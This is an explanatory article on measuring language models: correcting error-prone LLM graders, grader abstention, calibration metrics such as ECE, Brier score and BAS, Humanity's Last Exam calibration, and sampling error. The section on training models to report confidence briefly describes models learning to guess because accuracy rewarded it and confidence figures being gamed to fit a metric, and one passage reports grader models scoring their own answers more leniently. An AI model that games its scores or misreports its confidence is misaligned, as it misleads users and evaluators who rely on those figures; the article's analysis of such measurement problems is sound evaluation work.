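Suppose 95% of the grader's passes and 70% of its fails are right. An audit with equal numbers of each would find an accuracy of 82.5%. The accuracy would be about 92% if each verdict were weighted by how often the grader gives it. An evaluator can easily make this adjustment, but a reader who sees only the unweighted figure can't.

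### Correcting a grader that errs

The ranges above assume that decided verdicts are right, but some are wrong. In one of Rostane's examples, the grader wrongly passed a BoxDiff image for "chair above dog". Errors matter more for graders that never abstain, because their results don't show which cases are doubtful.

If the evaluator knows how often a grader errs, it is possible to correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the observed pass rate $p$ combines correct outputs that passed and wrong outputs that slipped through:

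$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true pass rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If a grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% passes 70% of a model's outputs, the true pass rate is $0.40/0.65$, or about 62%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 615 would be correct. The grader would pass 584 of those and about 116 of the 385 wrong ones, for a total of 700.

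This grader overstates any true pass rate below about 86% and understates any above it. A model with a true pass rate of 30% would appear to score 49.5%, and one with 95% would appear to score about 92%, so the grader shrinks the real gap of 65 points to 42. If the error rates are the same for both models, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$. Here $J$ is 0.65, so a real improvement of 3 points would show up as about 2.

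A legal benchmark shows how large the correction can be in practice. For *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers checked a grader model's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports these results, as percentages of all answers:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

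The grader agreed with the humans 88.3% of the time, but it passed 62.1% of the answers and the humans passed 72.0%. Nearly all its errors were rejections of answers the humans had passed, so they didn't cancel out. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but left out some detail.

From the table, the grader's sensitivity is 85.0% and its specificity is 96.8%. If another model scored 50% with this grader and the error rates stayed the same, its corrected score would be about 57%.

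Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, usually from a few hundred outputs that people have labelled, and the correction magnifies any error in them. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the human-labelled set. In the example with a corrected score of 62%, if $n$ is 1,000 and people have labelled 100 outputs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points. The uncorrected score of 70% would have an interval of about ±3 points, which is narrower but centred on the wrong number.

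Running the grader on more outputs would help only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the interval would still be about ±6.7 points, because the extra outputs would not improve the estimates of the grader's error rates. If people had labelled 200 random outputs from the model and reported the share that were correct, the interval would also be about ±6.7 points, so in this case the grader would add nothing to the human labels.

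Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than human labels alone. None of the seven grader models they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On AlpacaEval, which they consider easier, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The comparison assumes that human labels are correct, so a noisy or biased annotator would weaken the case for relying on people.

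### When the error rates differ between models

GenEval shows why it is risky to measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to every new model, although the correction is most attractive if an evaluator can do this.

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap between GenEval's scores and human judgment "benchmark drift". GenEval overstated Stable Diffusion 2.1's score by 2.4 points and understated the scores of later models by 3.1 to 17.7 points. But a gap like this can widen even if the grader gets no worse, because a grader that fails a fixed share of correct images understates a model's score by more points as more of its images become correct.

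In a rough check against their figures, a grader with 87% sensitivity and 86% specificity on every model would reproduce GenEval's scores to within 2 points for six of the eight models. GenEval scored the other two, Flux.1-dev and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, about 4.5 and 6.6 points lower than such a grader would. The fit suggests that much of the gap comes from better models, and that Flux and Gemini have an additional problem with GenEval's grader. It doesn't prove that the error rates stayed constant, since changes in sensitivity and specificity can offset each other.

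A shared correction can't solve that problem. It would raise Gemini's score from 75.4% to about 84%, still well below the 93.1% that people gave it. It also can't change the ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Gemini would still rank third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people ranked it first.

Replacing the detector with a newer model helps for a while. VQAScore asks a vision-language model whether a picture matches its prompt. Kamath and colleagues tested it with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people about image models released before it and less well about those released after it.

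GenEval 2 introduces Soft-TIFA, a method that asks a separate question about each object, attribute and relation, then combines the probabilities of the right answers. Soft-TIFA showed less of this decline. Given a random correct picture and a random incorrect one, it scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Although it orders pictures well, its average score can overstate the pass rate. It gave Gemini an average of 44.6% on GenEval 2, but people judged only 31.0% of Gemini's pictures to be entirely correct.

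The same problem arises when a language-model grader scores different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points, which made the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

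This happens because the shared correction divides the observed gap by $J$. Dividing by $J$ restores a real gap to its true size, but it also magnifies any error caused by the grader treating the two models differently. Mistral Large had a $J$ of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's.

Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts from the accuracy that people found in a labelled sample of the model's own answers, $\bar{Y}$, and adjusts it using the grader's pass rates on the full test and on that sample:

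$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero if the grader is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still did not contain the true gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any correction. In biology, both were clear warning signs. In mathematics, they looked acceptable because the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points between two models whose true accuracies differed by 0.3.

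Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because methods like PPI++ can fail when the labelled sample is easier or harder than the test. Suppose the grader with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity is checked on a sample where half the answers are correct. It passes 62.5% of them, which is 12.5 points too many. On a test where 90% of the answers are correct, it passes 88.5%. Subtracting the 12.5 points would give 76%, while the older formula would give the correct 90%.

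The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The older formula requires the grader's error rates to be the same in both sets, and PPI++ requires the labelled sample to represent the test. An evaluator can meet both requirements by having people label a random sample of each model's answers from the actual test. This takes more work because every new model needs new labels, and such labelling is most of the work that an automatic grader saves.

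### Graders that abstain or look for more evidence

A grader could instead identify its own doubtful verdicts and leave those to people, but offering it that option doesn't seem to be enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave ten physicians and nine grader models the same choice of "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain" when grading short answers to 3,800 medical questions, with five answers per question.

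The physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder. Seven of the nine grader models each abstained on at most 0.51% of the 19,000 answers (fewer than 100), and two of the strongest never abstained. Their verdicts were still open to doubt. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus about as well as an individual physician did, but the physicians often disagreed with each other. Four of the five models that graded their own answers also graded them more leniently than models from other families did. The graders ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and might have abstained more often with more of it.

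Researchers therefore measure the grader model's uncertainty from outside, rather than relying on the model to decide when to abstain, and accept a verdict only if the uncertainty is below a threshold. An early example, *Trust or Escalate* (2024), sets the threshold so that, with high probability, accepted verdicts agree with the majority of human annotators at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If one grader's uncertainty about a case is too high, the case can go to another grader, so the evaluator can start with a cheap model and use an expensive one only for the difficult cases.

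Deciding when a grader should abstain first requires a good measure of its uncertainty. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies graders that choose the better of two answers. These graders often favour whichever answer comes first, so their confidence can come from the order of the answers rather than their quality. SCOPE runs each comparison in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a grader gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first but only 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the comparison counts as highly uncertain.

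The second requirement is a threshold that still works on new cases. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, and a threshold accepts 100 verdicts in the human-labelled set. Ordinary tuning would allow 10 errors among them. SCOPE allows only 9, because its formula leaves room for one further error on the next case. This keeps the error rate within the target on average, over repeated draws of labelled and new cases. A stricter method, based on Clopper–Pearson confidence bounds, allows only 4 errors, but an evaluator who fixed the threshold in advance can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is within the target.

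In tests on three sets of human preferences, SCOPE's error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, against a target of 10%. However, Badshah and colleagues removed all the comparisons that people had called a tie. A grader has the best reason to abstain in those cases, and the tests provide little evidence of how SCOPE would handle them.

Abstaining is wasteful if the grader only lacks a fact that it could look up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a grader model search the web when it is unsure, grade the answer again, and abstain only if it is still unsure. The method was tested on factual questions without giving the grader the reference answers. On one dataset, with a target error rate of 20%, searching raised the Qwen3-8B grader's coverage from 7% to 82%. But searching made the grader less certain about 14% to 29% of answers, so the method applies a second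 threshold after the search.

Coverage depends heavily on how many errors the evaluator will tolerate. These are the results for a larger grader, Qwen3-14B, on answers that Qwen3-8B gave to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Target error rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's coverage | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% | 100% |

With a target error rate of 5%, the grader leaves nearly everything undecided. Raising the target to 25% lets it decide everything, but up to a quarter of its verdicts may be wrong. On most benchmarks, neither result would be enough to separate two similar models.

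The average error rates stayed within the target in all 32 combinations of grader, tested model and dataset. They also stayed within it when the researchers repeated the searches three months later and got mostly different pages. But in the main results, another language model decided which verdicts were right by comparing each answer with the reference. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with that model and doesn't account for its mistakes. The proof also covers only thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the method searches many pairs and picks the best. The researchers offer a stricter version that accounts for this search.

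Any such guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, which may not hold for a new model, as happened with GenEval's detector and Gemini. Coverage can also differ between the models being compared. With a 20% target on HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B, as the grader, reached a verdict on 86% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 53% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Comparing the two on decided answers alone would ignore 14% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 47% of Llama's.

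A guaranteed error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are wrong passes or wrong fails. Suppose a grader decides 80 of 100 answers, passing 48 and failing 32, and exactly 10% of those verdicts, or 8, are wrong. If all 8 are wrong passes and every undecided answer is incorrect, 40 of the 100 answers are correct. If all 8 are wrong fails and every undecided answer is correct, the total is 76.

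## What a confidence figure means and how to test it

A model or grader can abstain sensibly only if some signal shows which of its answers are doubtful. This signal is usually a percentage, and quite different procedures can produce the same percentage.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in the procedure makes it match how often the model is right. The number also reflects the model's tendency to produce certain numbers, such as 95.

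Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next one. If the answer is a single label, such as "positive" for a film review, the probability of that label can serve as the confidence. It measures how likely the model is to produce that label rather than another. For longer answers, the probability also depends on the phrasing, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer but split the probability. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, note that some widely used services, including OpenAI's and Claude's, don't give users these probabilities.

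The remaining option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. If three of four runs return "positive", the confidence is 75%. This measures consistency, so a model that has learned a false fact and repeats it every time gets 100%. It also cost more in Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, where four runs cost four times as much as one plain answer, while asking for a stated confidence cost 1.7 times as much.

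None of these numbers can be read as a probability of being right until someone has compared it with results. This also applies to the verdict confidence in SpatialBench-UC.

### Calibration error

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence each, and seven are right. Its confidence was 20 points higher than its accuracy on those answers. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, though, because a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. If 70 out of 100 were right at the same confidence, bad luck would no longer be a believable explanation.

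To summarise a whole test, evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_m$ and accuracy $a_m$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m - c_m|$$

If the same model also gives ten answers at 60% and gets six right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all 20 answers is 10 points. Some benchmarks use the root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result here is higher, at 14 points, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

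Neither version shows whether the model was too confident or not confident enough. The result can also depend on where the bins begin. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has 90% confidence in two right answers, 99% in a wrong one and 1% in another wrong one. If the answers at 90% and 99% fall into separate bins, the ECE is 30 points. If they share a bin, the errors partly cancel and the ECE is 20 points.

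### Calibrated but useless

A model's stated confidence can have no calibration error and still not help users tell which answers are right. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model E states 60% confidence every time. Model F states 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 15% on the other 40, of which it gets 6 right.

Both models have an ECE of zero. Someone using Model F can keep the 60 confident answers, accept a 10% error rate on them, and look up the rest, but someone using Model E can't tell which answers to check. Any developer could turn a model into Model E by measuring its average accuracy and printing that number next to every answer.

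Model E lacks discrimination, meaning that its right answers don't get higher confidence than its wrong ones. The risk–coverage curve can show this, but not whether the confidence figures match actual accuracy. It depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would look the same if Model F's figures were 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 15%.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is sensitive to both. If $s$ is the stated confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer scores $(s-Z)^2$. The model's score is the average, and lower is better.

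Suppose the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right. The expected score is then

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number. The other term is zero only when $s=p$, so the model gets the lowest (best) expected score by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

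This result depends on squaring the distance. If the penalty were the plain distance $|s-Z|$, it would average 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would score better by exaggerating its confidence. Wu and colleagues use this plain distance in their worked examples and call it "unbinned" ECE, but it differs from the usual ECE and rewards different behaviour.

The Brier score also splits into parts. Group together all the answers with the same stated confidence. Group $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the answers, confidence $s_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the overall accuracy is $\bar a$. Within a group, the average score is $(s_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$, by the same algebra as above. Adding up the groups and rearranging gives

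$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

The calibration term penalizes a model for stating confidence figures that don't match how often it is right, and the discrimination term rewards it for separating answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. The table adds Model G, which sorts its answers exactly as Model F does but states 99% where F states 90%, and 60% where F states 15%.

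| Model | ECE | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| G | 23 points | 0.086 | 0.135 | 0.191 |

Model G is badly calibrated but still beats Model E. Unlike Model E, it can also be repaired by relabelling its confidence figures. An evaluator with some labelled answers could easily work out that "99%" from this model means 90% and that "60%" means 15%.

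The last term of the formula depends only on accuracy, so comparing Brier scores between models of different ability is risky. A model that gets 10% of its answers right can score 0.09 by giving 10% confidence every time. That is better than Model F's score, even though F is more accurate and its confidence figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones far better. Reporting each term separately avoids this problem.

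### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The Brier score penalizes a confidence figure that is 20 points too high as much as one that is 20 points too low. Wu and colleagues, who published their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) in April 2026, argue that overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence.

They imagine a user who accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least some threshold $t$. Answers then score as they would under an open rubric, with 1 point for a right one, a loss of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one and nothing for a rejected one. Users differ in how cautious they are, so BAS averages the result over every threshold from 0 to 1. For a single answer, the integral comes to

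$$U(s,Z) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

| Stated confidence | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.50 | +0.90 | +0.99 | +1.00 |
| Wrong answer | −0.19 | −1.40 | −3.62 | −8.21 |

The expected score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$, and its slope is $(p-s)/(1-s)$. The score rises until $s$ reaches $p$ and falls afterwards, so BAS is a proper scoring rule too. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.34 if it states 70%, 0.29 if it states 50%, and 0.21 if it states 90%.

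Log loss, an older proper scoring rule, also penalizes confident errors heavily, but it gives the same penalty to a right answer with 1% confidence as to a wrong answer with 99% confidence. BAS scores the first about 0 and the second −3.62.

Wu and colleagues asked 12 models to answer questions and give a confidence figure for each answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, the medical exam benchmark MedQA, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions.

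| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | MedQA | 91.0% | 2.6% | 0.74 |
| GPT-oss-120b | AIME | 75.0% | 7.2% | 0.57 |
| GPT-oss-120b | SimpleQA | 12.0% | 58.5% | −0.66 |
| Mistral Medium | SimpleQA | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SimpleQA | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 |
| GPT-4o | AIME | 11.7% | 73.8% | −5.06 |

All 12 models had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA, where a model that gave 0% confidence every time would have beaten them all with a score of zero. More accurate models usually had more reliable confidence, but GPT-4o solved more AIME problems than Mistral Small (11.7% against 5.0%) and had a much lower BAS (−5.06 against −1.68).

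Mistral Medium and Llama 3.3 have nearly the same accuracy, ECE and area under the risk–coverage curve (0.74 and 0.75) on SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 has a far lower BAS because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

That sensitivity is the purpose of BAS, but it also makes the score fragile. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues count any stated 100% as 99.99%, which limits the loss for a wrong answer to 8.21 points. With a cap of 99.9999%, the same error would lose 12.82 points. A model that habitually rounds 99% up to 100% could fall a long way in the ranking, and how far would depend on the arbitrary choice of cap.

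The wording of the request also has a large effect. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable one, Llama 3.3's BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to −0.42. Accuracy and the ordering of answers hardly changed. A published calibration result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a product that asks for confidence differently may get quite different numbers.

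Wu and colleagues also relabelled the confidences, using a separate set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions to learn how often answers at each stated level were correct. Llama 3.3's ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 84.1% to 1.8%, but their BAS afterwards was only 0.024 and 0.004, respectively. By the formula above, a model that stated its average accuracy on every question would get about 0.020 with Llama 3.3's accuracy and 0.004 with Phi-4's, so on this measure both relabelled models were very close to Model E.

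### The Distributional Correctness Score

BAS looks only at the confidence in the chosen answer. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that it also matters where the rest of the probability goes. Burns adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability the model assigns to each option. If $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, $P_W$ the total for all the wrong ones and $p_{\text{idk}}$ that of "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) in its default form is

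$$\text{DCS} = (p_c - P_W)(1-p_{\text{idk}})$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 0. Suppose two models both put 40% on the correct option. One spreads 59% over wrong answers and puts 1% on "I don't know", and gets −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and gets +0.12. Accuracy would count both as correct, since the correct option is the most probable one in each case.

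Burns tested six models of up to about 8 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

A model can get a negative DCS by failing to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, as well as by being confidently wrong. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the real options scores 0 if there are two options, −0.5 if there are four and −0.8 if there are ten. Every model scored close to zero on tests with two options, such as PIQA and Winogrande, and some of the lowest scores were on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten.

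More seriously, DCS rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model's estimates are a 60% chance that A is correct and a 40% chance that B is. Reporting those figures gives an expected score of 0.04, while reporting 100% for A gives 0.20. With the default settings, the best policy is to put 100% on the most likely answer when its chance is above 50%, and 100% on "I don't know" when it is below. The net score encourages the same policy.

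Burns says that DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, arguing that exam questions have fixed answers, unlike tomorrow's weather, so it makes little sense to ask how often an option is correct. But a user can observe how often a model is right across all the questions where it reports 60%, and needs that frequency to decide whether to check an answer. DCS seems reasonable for studying how existing models spread their doubt, but training models on it would teach them to understate that doubt.

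### Too few distinct values

Every threshold rule relies on the evaluator being able to raise the threshold slightly and reject a few more answers. Stated confidences often don't allow this because they cluster at a few values. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, as did both models with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

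As a result, an evaluator who wanted 98% accuracy on SST-2 could either reject the least confident 23.6% of the classifications, which left an accuracy of 97.9%, or move to the next available threshold and reject 39.7%.

The gaps also distort comparisons between methods. A common measure is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the evaluator rejects more. Because this curve plots accuracy instead of the risk shown in a risk–coverage curve, a larger area is better. If a method has only a few thresholds, the evaluator has to decide how to fill in the curve between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next threshold.

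These are the areas for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four datasets.

| Source of the confidence | Linear | Rank | Stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four runs | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated, with two candidate answers | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Stated, averaged over four runs | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

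Agreement among four runs ranks as the best confidence measure when sloping lines join the points on the curve, and as the worst when they don't. Agreement has very few possible values, and by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the evaluator has rejected everything. The sloping line therefore climbs towards 100% through thresholds that don't exist. Token probabilities take so many values that how the points are joined makes no difference.

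Linear interpolation can give a worthless confidence method a high score. Confidences drawn at random got an area of 0.652, so the model was right roughly 65% of the time. A method that gave every answer the same confidence would correctly get a stepwise area of about 0.65. Its linear area would be the average of 0.65 and 1, or about 0.83, enough to come first in the table. Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to recommend the stepwise version. They also found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier papers, so some published rankings of confidence methods may be wrong.

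Their own remedy combines two of the methods. When a model writes "95", it also assigns some probability to other digits in each position. Averaging over those digits gave Qwen3-32B at least 630 distinct confidence values on each dataset, up from eight to twelve. An evaluator could then reach 98% accuracy on SST-2 by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the best method in the table, with about a quarter of the computation. The ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer values made thresholds more usable but left the confidence figures no better calibrated. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

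### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration error next to accuracy. It has 2,500 expert-level questions, about 41% of them in mathematics. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a 2026 paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, the evaluators prompt each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, use another model to check the answer against the reference, and compute the RMS calibration error.

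The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy. The top model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two are nearly tied on accuracy, at 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, identifies the one with the larger error as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Anyone comparing those two by accuracy alone would have almost no basis for choosing, and would miss a large difference in how far to trust their stated confidence.

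The published accuracy and RMS calibration error also limit what a model's average confidence can have been. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the RMS calibration error, so it can be at most the accuracy plus that error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
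| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

Calibration errors have fallen sharply since GPT-4o, but much of that drop could have happened without models getting any better at judging their own answers. A model that stated 92% confidence on every question would have an error of 89 points at GPT-4o's accuracy and 37 at the leader's. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right, and at that accuracy stating 92% every time would produce an error of only 12 points. The second-placed model's average confidence, however, can't have been above 67%, so it must have expressed real doubt about many questions.

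The way questions were selected for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) probably makes models look worse calibrated than they are. The organisers kept a question only if several leading models of the time failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% sure of its answers to 1,000 candidate questions and gets 200 wrong. If the benchmark keeps only those 200, the model will score 0% while reporting 80% confidence. This most affects the older models used for filtering, but newer models may make some of the same mistakes.

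The other feature is errors in the answer key, which also made agents look worse calibrated on τ-bench. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong.

Scale Labs stresses that calibration error is important but doesn't use it to rank models, and 2 of the 55 entries, including Anthropic's recent Sonnet 5.5 in fourth place, have no calibration figure. RMS calibration error also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model could therefore get a perfect 0 by stating its average accuracy every time. A Brier score computed from the same answers would reflect both calibration and discrimination.

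### Training a model to report its confidence

If confidence scores begin to influence which models people buy, developers will train models to do well on them. Models learned to guess because accuracy scores rewarded it, and the confidence they report may likewise come to reflect only what the metric rewards.

A developer can game ECE by having the model state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be right. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and BAS, don't reward this. Training a model to do well on them pushes it towards stating the true probability that each answer is right, which is what users want. Wu and colleagues show that this remains true of BAS when the evaluator gives cautious users more weight, provided that every threshold has some weight.

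A model rewarded only by the Brier score could get a perfect score by giving a nonsensical answer to every question and stating 0% confidence. The developer can prevent this by subtracting the Brier score from the ordinary reward for a right answer, which gives $Z-(s-Z)^2$. If the model truthfully states its chance of being right, $p$, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so the reward favors choosing the answer most likely to be right as well as stating confidence truthfully. BAS doesn't need this change, because nonsense at 0% confidence scores zero and an answer with any chance of being right scores above zero on average if its confidence is stated truthfully.

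So the reply to the objection is right about incentives. But it proves only that honest reporting is the best strategy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being correct, and a model may not be able to. It also applies only to the questions that the developer scores.

The evidence on this second point is discouraging. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their chance of answering a factual multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. On questions similar to the training data, the trained confidence followed the models' accuracy. In other domains it followed their consistency instead, meaning how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option.

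The models also began to track their own consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and that ability was mostly limited to material similar to what they had trained on. Consistency is a fairly good guide to accuracy when a model's errors are scattered guesses, but it fails on a misconception, where the model picks the same wrong option every time and its trained confidence is high. Yax and colleagues conclude that calibration training may not teach models a general ability to notice their confident errors.

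Relabelling needs few labelled answers but has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues found that 50 labelled SimpleQA answers reduced GPT-oss-120b's ECE to 6.3%, about as low as 1,000 did, although 10 left it at 23.9%. But those labels show only what the model's confidence figures mean on SimpleQA, where it is right 12% of the time. Applying the same relabelling to medical questions would push most confidences down to near 12% on a test where the model gets 91% right.

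A developer who reports good calibration needs to say which questions were used to test it, and a buyer with different questions needs to repeat the test. The most revealing questions are those the model gets wrong in the same way every time. If the model is as confident in these answers as in those it consistently gets right, the confidence figure is measuring consistency, and asking the model again will not expose the error.

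## Sampling error and the reproduction of a score

Even if every stated confidence were perfectly calibrated, the benchmark score would still have sampling error from the choice of questions and from chance in a single run.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error, which is roughly how far the observed pass rate typically falls from the pass rate on the whole set, is

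$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way from the measured score. A model that passes 85% of HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 2.8 points, so its interval extends about 5.5 points either way, from 79.5% to 90.5%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew their own 164 problems and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate.

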